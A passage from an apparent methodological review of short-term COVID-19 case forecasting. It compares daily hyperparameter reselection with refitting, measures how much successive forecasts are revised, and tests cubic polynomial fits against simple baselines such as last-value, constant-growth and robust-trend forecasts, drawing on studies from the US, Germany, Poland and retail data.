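The two schemes did about equally well. Averaging their forecasts gave the lowest error on three of the four measures and came very close on the fourth. Here "fixed" and "variable" describe settings across places, whereas Javid and colleagues compared settings over time. The SIkJα result therefore does not directly contradict theirs, and a three-day test is also weak evidence.

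Srivastava and Prasanna chose from 410 combinations of $k$, $J$ and $\alpha$ using three days of validation data, so their results offer some evidence about selection noise. In an earlier test without travel data, trained on data up to 18 March, separate settings for each US state gave an average error of 9.7% on the validation days and 18.5% on the three days after. Shared settings gave 23.6% and 19.5%. Separate tuning cut the validation error by more than half but improved the later forecasts by only one percentage point. For countries, it made the later forecasts slightly worse. Srivastava and Prasanna described the separate settings as prone to overfitting.

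By July the group was choosing hyperparameters more cautiously. In *Fast and Accurate Forecasting of COVID-19 Deaths Using the SIkJα Model*, Srivastava, Xu and Prasanna (2020) lengthened the validation period to seven days and cut the candidate pairs of $k$ and $J$ from 41 to at most nine, partly by ruling out blocks shorter than a week. They gave each US county its state's settings because tuning separately for places with few infections could overfit. For deaths, they kept the settings fixed because they had seen no significant improvement from "identifying new hyper-parameters every time". This comes closest to a test of reselecting hyperparameters over time, but they gave no figures, and deaths usually change more smoothly than cases.

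Computing time was not the reason for their caution. Choosing settings for all the US states took 2.8 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

*The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections* (Srivastava, 2022) reports that the group eventually tuned the hyperparameters only occasionally, when fixing errors or adding new variables, although an automated script had produced new forecasts every day since May 2020. For cases, the group settled on two blocks of seven days and an $\alpha$ of 0.9, which roughly halves the weight of the data for each week of age.

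Srivastava reports that the group's US case forecasts had the best weighted interval score among models submitted consistently in 2020 and 2021. That record covers several waves and is evidence against the view that daily reselection is essential. The group did not run the same model with and without daily reselection, so the record does not show that reselection would have made the forecasts worse.

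Forecasters can also spread probability over several settings instead of choosing one. *COFFEE* (2021), a COVID-19 model with three tuning parameters, compares each combination's forecasts with held-out data and gives more probability to the combinations that came closer. Combinations that nearly tie get similar probabilities, so a small change in their scores has only a small effect on the forecast.

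Al Aawar and Srivastava (2022), in *Random Forest of Epidemiological Models for Influenza Forecasting*, ran SIkJα with 30 combinations of settings and trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to combine the 30 forecasts. In a retrospective test on US influenza admissions in 2022, the final version, whose design they had revised during the season, had a mean absolute error of 14.1, against 20.8 for the official baseline. The version they submitted in real time had an error of 22.6, worse than the baseline. In tests on the 2017 to 2019 seasons, the forest did better when it used only recent counts and population, without the 30 forecasts. Combining settings may be safer than selecting one, but it cannot make up for a model that is poorly suited to the data.

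### Evidence from business and retail series

Research outside epidemiology separates refitting from reselection more clearly. Spiliotis and Petropoulos tested mainly exponential smoothing models on large collections of monthly business series and daily retail sales. They varied how often they reselected the model's form, which determines whether it includes a trend or a seasonal pattern. Between reselections, they re-estimated the smoothing parameters, the starting values, both or neither. They found that such partial updates can do at least as well as full ones, and the same held for popular machine-learning methods.

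Katz tested this on 47,982 monthly series, refitting the parameters every month and varying only how often the form was chosen again. Each model trained on the latest 36 months and forecast three months ahead. Choosing the form every fourth month was as accurate as choosing it every month. Choosing it once a year increased the error by 0.2%, and never choosing it again increased it by 0.9%. Every policy included monthly refitting, so these results do not imply that a forecaster can skip it.

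Katz also found direct evidence of selection noise. One policy replaced a model's form early if another form had done clearly better over the last 12 months. Where this policy and a fixed schedule differed, the replacement had an average scaled error of 0.714, compared with 0.687 for the model on the schedule. Choosing the replacement with a statistical criterion computed on all 36 months instead made early reselection slightly better than the schedule. A short validation period may be enough to detect that a model is failing but not to choose its replacement.

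These series are less volatile than epidemic counts, but Katz also simulated sudden changes. After a permanent shift in level, choosing the form again every month worked best. When the data contained isolated outliers, infrequent reselection gave errors 8% to 11% lower than monthly reselection. After a temporary burst, never reselecting reduced the error by 6%. Epidemic data contain both lasting and brief disturbances. A new variant changes growth for weeks, while a laboratory clearing its backlog distorts the count for a day or two. The forecaster may not know that morning which has happened.

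*On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) examines how often to refit ten machine-learning models, using 28,298 daily series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Each model learned from all the series in a collection at once. Between refits, its parameters stayed fixed, but it still took the newest sales as inputs.

For point forecasts, the best interval between refits was about three to four weeks for the daily data and eight to ten weeks for the weekly data. For probabilistic forecasts, it was about two weeks for the daily data and four weeks for the weekly data. The differences were small, and even a model that was never refit during the test year usually had a point-forecast error less than 5% higher. Zanotti found the best interval for each series from the same test results, so selection noise affects these figures too.

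His results provide little evidence about daily updating during an epidemic. For the daily data, he refit the models at most once a week. He also set the hyperparameters once and never reselected them, and he calls for research on how reselection interacts with refitting.

The retail intervals are a poor guide to how often an epidemic model needs refitting. Retail sales and case counts are both noisy, with weekly patterns and unusual values around holidays. But most of these patterns return every year, and every daily series in Zanotti's study had at least two years of history. He attributes the small benefit of refitting to the absence of strong trends or lasting changes in demand. Cases can go from growing by 5% a day to falling by 5% a day, so a growth rate estimated three weeks ago may now have the wrong sign.

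The findings on reselection probably apply better to epidemics. Selection noise comes from having few validation days and many similar settings, and a new epidemic usually has fewer days of data than a shop. The main reason for doubt is that the best training window changes after a turning point, and neither Katz nor Zanotti tried changing the window.

### Separating refitting from reselection

To find out which operation helps, a researcher could run every combination of the two on the same origins and targets.

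| | Keep the settings | Choose the settings again daily |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the parameters** | Use one model, fitted before the test | Fit a model for every setting before the test, then use whichever has done best recently |
| **Refit daily** | Refit that model to the newest data | Choose the setting again, then refit |

The difference between the two cells in a row is the effect of reselection. If this difference is much larger in the top row than in the bottom one, reselection is mainly making up for stale parameters. An ELM or an autoregression suits this test because it can take new counts as inputs without being refit. A cubic with frozen coefficients can't use new counts this way, so the researcher would have to shift its curve to the latest count.

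The window length needs separate treatment from $\lambda$ and the number of hidden values, so one set of runs should reselect only the window length. All the ELM runs should use the same random numbers. Otherwise, a setting could score best because of a lucky draw.

Four further runs would make the results more useful. The first would reselect hyperparameters weekly. The second would keep a setting chosen on earlier waves, which is a stronger baseline than one chosen on a few weeks of early data. The third would average the forecasts from all the settings. The fourth would use the best setting for each day in hindsight. No forecaster could do this in real time, but it would show how much choosing the right setting could improve the forecasts and how much of that improvement daily reselection achieves.

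The test should cover several waves, with separate results for each horizon and for forecast origins near turning points. Each forecast should use the data vintage available at its origin. The main unit of evidence would be the wave rather than the daily forecast. The KTH conclusion would be supported if daily reselection of hyperparameters beat the setting from earlier waves in most of the new waves, with the model refit in both cases. If weekly reselection did just as well, the hyperparameters would still need updating, but not every day.

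## How much successive forecasts change

The KTH study recommended daily reselection because it kept predictions stable, meaning that a model's errors stayed at a similar level from day to day. In most research on forecast stability, however, a forecast is stable if the prediction for a given date changes little as the forecast origin moves towards that date.

A model's percentage error can stay steady while its forecasts for the same date change. Suppose the count on 1 June will be 1,000, and a model forecasts 1,100 one morning and 900 the next. The absolute percentage error is 10% both times, but the forecast has fallen by 200 cases overnight. A hospital planning for 1 June may already have postponed operations because of the first figure.

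### Vertical and horizontal stability

*On Forecast Stability* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2023) defines *vertical stability* as agreement between forecasts for the same day from different origins, and *horizontal stability* as the smoothness of the forecasts for successive days from a single origin. The last-value baseline is perfectly stable horizontally because it predicts the same count for all 14 days. It is unstable vertically because every new count changes all its forecasts, even if the count is low only because it is Sunday.

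Horizontal stability is rarely a sensible goal for case forecasts, which should be steep when cases are growing fast. Vertical stability matters more to people who act on the forecasts, so the rest of this section covers it.

Van Belle, Crevits and Verbeke (2023), in *Improving forecast stability using deep learning*, measured it with the *symmetric mean absolute percentage change* (sMAPC). Suppose two successive forecasts have $m$ days in common. If $u_t$ is the earlier forecast for day $t$ and $v_t$ is the later one, then

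$$\text{sMAPC} = \frac{100\%}{m}\sum_{t}\frac{|v_t - u_t|}{\left(|u_t| + |v_t|\right)/2}.$$

Two successive 14-day forecasts share 13 days, so $m = 13$. Each term is the change in one day's forecast divided by the average of the two forecasts for that day. Zero means no change, and the maximum is 200%. In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, the formula has a minus sign in the denominator. This must be a misprint, because with positive forecasts every term would then have the same size, no matter how much the forecast changed.

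For example, suppose all 14 counts in the window lie exactly on the line with a fitted level of 200 cases and growth of 0.05 a day. The line predicts 210 cases for the next day, but the authority reports 168, 20% fewer. The forecaster then refits the line to the newest 14 days.

| Day | First forecast | Forecast a day later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 221 | 207 | 6.4% |
| 7 | 284 | 258 | 9.6% |
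| 14 | 403 | 350 | 14.0% |

The sMAPC over all 13 shared days is 10.2%. The change grows with the horizon because the low count reduces both the fitted level and the estimated growth rate, and the effect of the lower growth rate accumulates each day.

### Where the revision comes from

The forecaster could have responded to the low count in other ways. The table compares them, starting each time from the same first forecast.

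| Response to the count of 168 | New forecast for day 14 | sMAPC |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the newest count, keep the old growth rate | 322 | 22.2% |
| Refit with the same 14-day window | 350 | 10.2% |
| Switch to a 7-day window, then refit | 266 | 26.9% |

Refitting gives the steadiest forecast here because the fitted line averages the low count with 13 others instead of starting from it. Refitting therefore does not always make forecasts less stable. Switching windows more than doubles the revision, even though either case adds only one new count.

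A model with random starting values, such as the extreme learning machine, has another source of revisions: if it draws new random numbers each morning, its forecast changes even when the data do not. Godahewa and colleagues call agreement between forecasts from the same origin for the same day *replicability*. Reusing the same random numbers prevents these revisions, but the forecast still depends on an arbitrary draw. Averaging the forecasts from many draws reduces that dependence. The KTH paper reports errors averaged over 100 draws, which does not show how much a single network's forecast would change from one day to the next.

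New data can also include corrections to counts for earlier days. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes the COVIDcast database, which stores the date of the events and the date of issue for every figure. With both dates, a researcher can rerun yesterday's model on the corrected history, add the new day, refit the model, and then repeat model selection. The change in the forecast at each step gives an estimate of that step's contribution to the total change, although the estimates depend somewhat on the order of the steps.

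Revisions caused by new data, corrections and refitting are useful when they reflect a real change in the epidemic. Reselecting settings is useful when the best setting has really changed, but not when two nearly tied settings swap ranks. Revisions caused by random numbers are never useful, because they contain no information about the epidemic.

### Stable and wrong

A forecaster can make forecasts perfectly stable by ignoring the data. Predicting 200 cases for every future day, for example, gives an sMAPC of zero. But if cases start at 200 and double every two weeks, that forecast is half the true count after two weeks and a quarter after four. Caljon, Vercauteren and colleagues (2024) warn in *Using dynamic loss weighting to boost improvements in forecast stability* that a neural network trained too strongly for stability can learn to predict the same number whatever its inputs.

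But a correct revision can make forecasts look unstable. Suppose cases turn from 5% daily growth to a 5% daily decline, and a forecaster recognizes this a day later. The forecast for day 14 falls from 403 to the correct value of 99, and the sMAPC is 74%. A low sMAPC is therefore desirable only when two methods have similar errors.

Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, simulated two forecasters who predict the demand for a product three times before it goes on sale. On average, the first forecaster's successive predictions are too high by 4, 2 and 1 units, or too low by the same amounts. The second's errors have the same sizes but alternate in sign, for example 4 too high, then 2 too low, then 1 too high.

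The two forecasters had almost identical accuracy scores at every horizon, but the second one's revisions were three times as large. A simulated seller, who paid extra to add or cancel units late, earned 0.8% to 3.5% more with the first forecaster's steadier forecasts. If the seller placed the whole order at the last moment, profits were the same with both forecasters but lower than with early orders.

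The example shows that stability can have value even when accuracy is equal, though the costs were built into the example. Hospitals may face similar costs when they add and cancel shifts, but a health official who only wants to know whether cases are rising has little reason to prefer the steadier forecaster.

### Retraining less often

In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti tested how the frequency of refitting affects forecast stability. He used three datasets: 4,227 daily series from a forecasting competition, daily sales of Walmart products, and weekly sales from online sellers. The main comparison covered ten *global* models, each trained on many series at once. Five were standard machine-learning methods, such as random forests, and five were neural networks. For daily data, the time between refits ranged from 7 days to 364 days, which meant no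 refitting during the test year.

With less frequent refitting, most global models' point forecasts were as stable or more stable, and their accuracy changed little. Zanotti recommends refitting daily models about every 21 to 30 days as a compromise between accuracy and stability. He found that regular refitting helped prediction intervals somewhat more than point forecasts.

He also tested exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which are *local* models, meaning that they are fitted to one series at a time. Refitting them less often made their forecasts steadily more stable and less accurate, a trade-off that the global models mostly avoided.

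A global model estimates its parameters from thousands of series, so an odd count in one shop hardly affects them. A model of one country's epidemic is more like a local model, which is fitted to a single series. In a line fitted to 14 daily counts, one odd count is a fourteenth of the data, and in the example above it lowered the two-week forecast by 13%. Fitting one model to thousands of counties together partly protects it against odd counts, though waves often reach many counties at once.

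As in his study of accuracy, Zanotti refit the daily models at most once a week, so at least six out of seven daily revisions came only from new inputs. He again did not tune the hyperparameters, so the study cannot show whether reselection makes forecasts less stable.

Spiliotis and Petropoulos come closer to testing that. According to Van Belle and colleagues' 2026 review, they found that exponential smoothing forecasts became more stable when they chose the model's form less often and re-estimated fewer parameters. But less frequent updating made forecasts from LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, slightly less stable. Spiliotis and Petropoulos attribute this to decision trees splitting the data at thresholds, which means a small change in an input can make the forecast jump. These jumps can happen even when the model is not updated.

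### Averaging with earlier forecasts

A forecaster can reduce revisions without changing the model by averaging each new forecast with the previous one for the same day. In the version that Godahewa and colleagues call *full interpolation*, the published forecast is

$$\tilde{y}_{t|n} = c\,\tilde{y}_{t|n-1} + (1-c)\,\hat{y}_{t|n},$$

where $\hat{y}_{t|n}$ is the model's new forecast for day $t$ from origin $n$, $\tilde{y}_{t|n-1}$ is the forecast already published, and $c$ is the weight on the old forecast. *Partial interpolation* uses the model's previous raw forecast instead of the published one. It generally gave less stable results, with no consistent gain in accuracy.

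Godahewa and colleagues tested both versions on five kinds of model. The table shows the results of full interpolation for N-BEATS, a neural network, on 48,000 monthly series from a forecasting competition, and for a linear regression on daily Walmart sales. Errors and revisions are relative to typical past changes in each series, and lower is better.

| Weight $c$ on old forecast | Monthly series: error | Monthly series: revision | Walmart: error | Walmart: revision |
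|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.638 | 0.307 | 1.009 | 0.251 |
| 0.2 | 0.634 | 0.275 | 1.003 | 0.197 |
| 0.6 | 0.651 | 0.147 | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| 0.8 | 0.683 | 0.082 | 0.996 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.753 | 0 | 1.027 | 0 |

A small weight on the old forecast improved both accuracy and stability. Even a weight of 0.8 slightly reduced the error for the Walmart series and cut revisions by three-quarters, but it increased the error for the monthly series by 7%. Godahewa and colleagues suggest this is because the Walmart series vary little, while the monthly series have stronger trends and seasonal patterns, which averaging can flatten. Epidemic counts also have strong trends, so the monthly result probably applies better to them.

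Averaging adds the most error at a turning point. In the example where the correct forecast for day 14 falls from 403 to 99, a weight of 0.5 would give a published forecast of 251 on the first day after the turn and 118 on the fourth. A weight of 0.8 would still give 224 on the fourth day, more than twice the true count. This assumes that the model's own forecast reflects the turn after one day. A line fitted to a 14-day window takes much longer to do so, and averaging adds to that delay.

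Averaging over settings at a single origin avoids this extra delay because it uses no old forecasts. After the count of 168, the forecaster who switched from a 14-day to a 7-day window cut the forecast for day 14 from 403 to 266. Averaging the logs of the two windows' forecasts every day would have cut it to 305. The averaged forecast still responds to the low count, but it does not depend on which window has the better validation score that morning. Averaging different models can also make successive forecasts change less. On the online sales data, Zanotti found an sMAPC of 51% for the average of the three most accurate models and 17% after adding a fourth. He attributes the improvement to combining neural networks with other machine-learning methods.

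Another approach is to train the model to produce stable forecasts. Van Belle, Crevits and Verbeke developed a version of N-BEATS that minimizes a weighted sum of forecast errors and changes between successive forecasts. In Godahewa and colleagues' tests, it reduced revisions by 26% on one set of monthly series while slightly improving accuracy. On the larger set in the table, it reduced revisions by 18% but raised the error by 1.6%. Such a network needs many series to train on, so averaging is more practical for a single country.

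### Revisions in epidemic forecasts

Epidemic researchers have more often described forecast revisions than measured them. *Mono 2-Deg Poly Fit + Doubling (d1)*, a page on the archived website coviz, extended quadratic curves fitted to the last 30, 7 and 3 days of COVID-19 cases and warned that the three-day curve would "flap around more wildly day-to-day" than the others. Three points determine a quadratic exactly, so that curve follows all the noise in them.

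A clearer example comes from Hubei, China. *Real-time forecasts of the 2019-nCoV epidemic in China* (2020) compares three models' five-day forecasts of cumulative cases, made daily from 5 to 9 February. One model, which builds the epidemic curve from several overlapping smaller waves, gave much higher forecasts on the first two days than on the last three. The later forecasts were for later dates, when the cumulative total should be higher, so the expected course of the epidemic must have been revised sharply downwards. The comparison doesn't show how much of the revision came from new data and how much from the refitted parameters.

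*EpiBeds*, a model of hospital demand in England, produced two-week projections twice a month from March to December 2020. Its parameter estimates changed each time, even though it was updated less often than daily. The projections were accurate unless transmission changed markedly during the two weeks.

Estimates of current transmission also change after publication, which changes the forecasts that start from them. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* tracks how the Swiss estimate for a given day changes as up to 21 more days of data arrive. The first estimates sometimes overshot or undershot the final value when transmission was changing quickly. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) found that real-time and later estimates for 2025 disagreed most near the peaks in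 hospital admissions, where the real-time estimates suggested that activity was still increasing. Large revisions were needed there, and a method that suppressed them would have prolonged the error.

*The role of inter-regional mobility in forecasting SARS-CoV-2 transmission* reports 14-day case forecasts from a Dutch model for the second half of 2020. The errors were fairly small while transmission was steady, as in October. But because the forecasts started from parameters one to two weeks old, they lagged when new restrictions changed transmission.

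None of these examples isolates the effect of daily reselection on vertical stability, but a daily rolling-origin evaluation already produces the forecasts needed to measure it. For each way of updating the model, a researcher could report the sMAPC and the share of revisions that moved the forecast closer to the eventual count. If reselection produced larger revisions than refitting alone, without increasing that share or reducing forecast errors, most of the extra movement would probably be noise.

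## Polynomial and other simple baselines

An error of 20% at two weeks is good if simple forecasts miss by 50%, but poor if they miss by 15%. The KTH study compared its neural network with a cubic polynomial, which is a weak baseline at long horizons because it turns a little noise in the recent counts into a very large forecast error.

### Why a cubic does badly at 14 days

Suppose the counts in a window of $w$ days follow a polynomial of degree $d$, plus independent noise $\varepsilon_k$ with standard deviation $\sigma$:

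$$y_k = p_0 + p_1k + \dots + p_dk^d + \varepsilon_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, w.$$

A line has $d = 1$ and a cubic has $d = 3$. Let $X$ be the matrix whose row for day $k$ is $(1, k, \dots, k^d)$. Least squares estimates the coefficients as $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\mathbf{y}$, and the errors in these estimates have covariance matrix $\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$. To forecast $h$ days past the end of the window, the forecaster combines the coefficients with the powers of the new day, $\mathbf{x} = (1, w+h, \dots, (w+h)^d)^\top$. The variance of the forecast is therefore

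$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}_{w+h}) = \sigma^2\,\mathbf{x}^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}\mathbf{x}.$$

For a line, this equals the noise term in the earlier comparison of window lengths. The table gives the standard error (the square root of the variance) for several polynomials. As before, the standard error leaves out the noise in the future count.

| Fit | 1 day ahead | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
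| Line, 14-day window | 0.56σ | 0.93σ | 1.4σ |
| Quadratic, 14-day window | 0.93σ | 3.2σ | 7.6σ |
| Cubic, 14-day window | 1.4σ | 11.5σ | 43.5σ |
| Cubic, 28-day window | 0.87σ | 3.1σ | 8.4σ |

Far beyond the window, the standard error grows roughly in proportion to the horizon for a line and to the cube of the horizon for a cubic. With a 14-day window, if the newest count is 10 cases too high, the two-week forecast rises by about 7 cases for the line and 239 for the cubic.

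A cubic can follow a curve that a straight line cannot. Suppose daily cases have grown exponentially at a rate of 0.05 per day to reach 200, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20 cases. If growth continues, the count in two weeks will be 403. A line fitted to the raw counts of the last 14 days forecasts 297 on average, while a cubic forecasts 395. But noise makes individual cubic forecasts much worse, as the typical (root mean squared) errors show.

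| Horizon | Last value | Line | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 22 cases | 14 cases | 29 cases |
| 7 days | 86 cases | 42 cases | 230 cases |
| 14 days | 204 cases | 109 cases | 871 cases |

The last-value baseline beats the cubic at all three horizons, even though it predicts no growth and cases are growing steadily. At 14 days, the cubic would be more accurate only if the noise were below about 5 cases a day. A 28-day window would cut the cubic's 14-day error to about 170 cases, slightly better than the last value but worse than the line. Javid and colleagues chose their window by cross-validation, so it may have been longer than 14 days. Even so, a model that beats a cubic two weeks ahead could be worse than repeating the latest count.

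### Polynomials on logs and on cumulative counts

The same formula applies to log counts, but an error in the log count multiplies or divides the forecast count by some factor. With noise of 0.1, a line fitted to 14 days has a standard error of 0.14 two weeks ahead, so a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.15. The factor is 2.1 for a quadratic and nearly 80 for a cubic. Steady exponential growth is already a straight line on the log scale, so the cubic's extra flexibility doesn't help until the growth rate changes.

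A cumulative count rises so smoothly that a cubic seems to fit it almost perfectly. But an error in one day's count stays in every later total, so errors in neighbouring totals are strongly correlated and the formula above no longer holds. If the daily counts have independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a 14-day cubic's two-week forecast of the total has a standard error of about $65\sigma$. An analyst who estimated the noise from the fit's residuals and put it into the formula would expect about $33\sigma$. The residuals are misleadingly small because the cubic follows much of the accumulated noise.

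This error can also look small because the total is large. In the earlier example of a country with 26,000 cases and 500 more each day, noise of 50 cases a day gives a standard error of about 3,260 cases two weeks ahead. That is 10% of the new total of 33,000, but 47% of the 7,000 cases added over those two weeks.

Polynomial forecasts can be misleadingly reassuring, as one from February 2020 shows. In *Forecast of the evolution of the contagious disease caused by novel coronavirus*, Gamero, Tamayo and Martínez-Román (2020) used 25 days of data to fit a straight line to the daily changes in the log of China's cumulative case count, which is equivalent to modelling the log of the count as a quadratic. The line reached zero growth on 12 or 13 February, with a maximum of 45,090 cases, and they concluded that this did not appear to be a major epidemic. China's official total passed 80,000 by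 early March, partly because Hubei province had begun to count patients diagnosed without a laboratory test.

Gamero and colleagues chose the polynomial's degree by leaving out one day at a time and predicting it from the others, which has the same weakness as shuffled cross-validation. They also found that the predicted maximum had hardly changed since the start of February, and that giving less weight to older data made little difference. The forecast was stable, but these checks could not show whether the quadratic would hold beyond the data or whether the definition of a case would change.

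### Better simple forecasts

Several other baselines are almost as easy to compute as a cubic and much harder to beat.

| Baseline | Forecast | Should do best when |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | The newest count, repeated | Cases are level, or growth is about to reverse |
| Same weekday last week | The newest count from the same day of the week | Weekday effects are larger than a week's growth |
| Constant growth | The newest count, multiplied by the recent growth factor for each further period | Growth is fast and steady |
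| Robust trend | A smoothed trend, extended at its latest slope | Growth is moderate and reporting is irregular |
| Exponential smoothing | An average with more weight on newer counts, sometimes with a trend | Counts are noisy and change slowly |

The same-weekday baseline is identical to the last value at 7 and 14 days ahead, because both use the count on the forecast origin. The difference is largest at one day ahead, when the same-weekday forecast uses a count from six days before the origin. With a growth rate of 0.05 per day, that forecast is 30% too low, compared with 5% for the last value. However, the same-weekday baseline avoids forecasting Monday's count from a low Sunday count.

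Assuming constant growth gives a better forecast than repeating the last value only when growth is large compared with the noise. Suppose the log of each weekly total has independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$, and cases grow by $g$ a week on the log scale. If $z_n$ is the log of the latest total, the constant-growth forecast for next week is $z_n + (z_n - z_{n-1})$. Its expected squared error is $5\tau^2$, while the last value's is $g^2 + \tau^2$, so constant growth is better if $|g| > 2\tau$. If weekly totals are typically 5% off, cases must be growing or shrinking by more than about 10% a week for the constant-growth forecast to be better.

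The same calculation gives a slightly lower threshold of $\sqrt{3}\,\tau$ for forecasts two weeks ahead. But it assumes that growth does not change, which is less likely over two weeks than over one. When growth does change, extending the old trend can produce much larger errors than ignoring it, as in the turning-point example.

The simplest form of *exponential smoothing* updates a level $\ell_n = \alpha y_n + (1-\alpha)\ell_{n-1}$ and forecasts that level at every horizon. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the last-value baseline. On log counts, an $\alpha$ of 0.3 cuts the noise by 58%, but when cases grow at a rate of 0.05 a day, the level is about 11% too low. Versions with a trend reduce this lag but add noise. *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* applied models from this family to the worldwide case total as early as March 2020 because they suit short series.

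The most carefully designed of these baselines is the robust trend in *Trend estimation and short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases and deaths worldwide* (Krymova, Béjar and colleagues, 2021). It uses STL, a standard procedure that splits a series into a trend, a weekly pattern and a remainder. The method smooths overlapping six-week windows separately, so the weekly pattern can change over time. It removes outliers, spreads their cases over earlier days and smooths again.

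Krymova and colleagues then extend the latest slope, in a straight line if cases are rising and on the log scale if they are falling. A trend of 200 cases rising by 10 a day becomes 340 after two weeks, whereas a constant growth rate would give 403. A trend falling at the same relative rate becomes 99, whereas a straight line would reach zero after 20 days. Extending rises in a straight line makes forecasts too low in a long rise but limits the overshoot after a peak.

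### Germany and Poland, one and two weeks ahead

A forecasting project in Germany and Poland ran three of these baselines alongside models from independent research teams. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram et al., 2021) covers ten weeks from October to December 2020, and *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram et al., 2022) adds twelve weeks from January to March 2021. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues fixed the evaluation rules in advance and collected the forecasts in real time, so the teams could not use later information.

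The last-value baseline repeated the latest weekly total. The constant-growth baseline extended the latest weekly growth rate if the last three totals had all risen or all fallen, and otherwise forecast a plateau. The third baseline was an exponential smoothing model. The table shows the mean absolute errors, in weekly cases, for these baselines, the median of the teams' forecasts, and Krymova and colleagues' trend model, which covered only one week ahead.

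| Country, period, horizon | Last value | Constant growth | Exponential smoothing | Robust trend | Teams' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, late 2020, 1 week | 18,475 | 12,016 | 15,383 | 10,963 | 11,534 |
| Poland, late 2020, 1 week | 28,164 | 18,311 | 22,497 | 7,633 | 14,196 |
| Germany, early 2021, 1 week | 12,756 | 8,823 | 15,583 | 7,861 | 7,344 |
| Poland, early 2021, 1 week | 16,407 | 9,448 | 10,784 | 6,323 | 7,130 |
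| Germany, late 2020, 2 weeks | 32,690 | 36,498 | 44,481 | – | 37,620 |
| Poland, late 2020, 2 weeks | 52,890 | 55,060 | 60,079 | – | 39,829 |
| Germany, early 2021, 2 weeks | 23,785 | 22,858 | 32,306 | – | 19,296 |
| Poland, early 2021, 2 weeks | 32,182 | 29,638 | 30,359 | – | 23,027 |

One week ahead, the constant-growth forecast had 31% to 42% less error than the last-value forecast in both countries and both periods. Two weeks ahead, its error was 4% to 12% higher than the last-value forecast's in late 2020 and 4% to 8% lower in early 2021.

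The difference between the periods fits the theory. In November 2020, German cases levelled off after a steep rise, and many models overshot. Cases stayed on a plateau, as the last-value baseline predicts, for about half of that test period. In early 2021, cases rose or fell for long stretches, and Bracher and colleagues found the constant-growth baseline "not easy to beat".

Constant growth also did relatively worse in smaller places. For individual German states and Polish provinces in early 2021, it still beat the last-value forecast one week ahead but was 2% to 5% worse two weeks ahead. Smaller counts are noisier, so a growth rate estimated from two weekly totals is less reliable.

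The weeks ran from Sunday to Saturday and teams could use data up to Monday, so a "one-week" forecast ended five days after the newest data and a "two-week" forecast twelve days after. The three baselines apparently used only complete weeks. The trend model works on daily data, so its input could include the first two days of the week it was predicting, which may explain part of its lead.

The best two-week forecasts used information outside the case series. In Poland in early 2021, one simulation model had an average error of 15,022 cases, about half that of the best baseline. It predicted the April peak largely because its team expected tighter restrictions, information that refitting or reselecting a curve could not have supplied.

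### The robust trend in more countries

Krymova and colleagues also tested their method every day from April 2020 in 80 countries with fairly regular reporting, using the data available at the time. They give the end date as December 2022, but it must be December 2021, because the outcomes come from data as of January 2022. For forecasts one week ahead, the method had a smaller mean absolute error than using the last weekly value as the forecast in 72 of the 80 countries. In the US, the error was 25% smaller.

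The method beat the baseline in only 42 of the 101 countries with less regular reporting. Many of these countries had few cases, and with delayed and batched reports, last week's average was often closer to the next total than the estimated trend. The choice of the 80 countries did not depend on how well the method worked, but the main result applies only to places with good data.

The trend method outperformed the baseline when cases were rising or falling by more than 3%, but the baseline did better when cases were nearly flat. Krymova and colleagues do not say whether this rate is daily or weekly, which matters because 3% a day compounds to 23% a week. The trend method also performed poorly where the trend changed direction quickly. When Ireland announced a lockdown on 21 October 2020, the method predicted a week of exponential growth, but cases began to fall almost the next day.

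The paper compares forecast errors for 31 European countries in 2021 with those of the European forecast hub's last-value baseline. One week ahead, the trend method had a smaller error than the baseline in 27 countries, and its error in the median country was 30% lower. Two weeks ahead, its error was smaller in 23 countries, and the median reduction was 18%. An ARIMA model ranked first in 10 countries at each horizon, more than any other method, including the hub's combined forecast. This is good evidence that a simple trend is useful for forecasting up to two weeks ahead, although the benefit shrinks with the horizon.

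### US models at four weeks

The best-known comparison with simple baselines, *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024), used a longer horizon. It evaluated forecasts from 51 models of US cases four weeks ahead, from July 2020 to January 2022. About two-thirds of the models had a larger average percentage error than a static baseline that repeated the latest value (48% error). About one-third did worse than a linear baseline that extended the change over the previous two weeks (54% error).

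The results varied greatly between waves. Only 4 models beat both baselines in summer 2020, but 32 did between February and July 2021, when the baselines' errors were 74% and 77%. Cases fell for much of that period, and a forecast that stays high while cases fall has a very large percentage error.

The comparison is also uneven, because it includes any model with forecasts for at least a quarter of the dates. The model with the lowest error, 5%, stopped forecasting after the second wave and covered no turning point. A fairer test would score each model and the baseline on the same dates, as Lopez and colleagues tried to do by adjusting for missing forecasts.

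Chharia and colleagues found that the models' errors rose from just under 25% at one week to about 50% at four. They did not report how the models compared with the baselines at shorter horizons, so their headline figures are of little use for judging forecasts up to 14 days ahead.

A study of deaths shows the effect of the horizon more clearly. In *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts*, Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher (2022) forecast US deaths by adding the latest smoothed weekly change to the latest number. Over one-week forecasts from June 2020 to June 2021, this method's total error was 49,925 deaths, compared with 52,885 for the CDC's combined forecast and 52,660 for repeating the last value. Four weeks ahead, the combined forecast had about 35% less error than the simple method.

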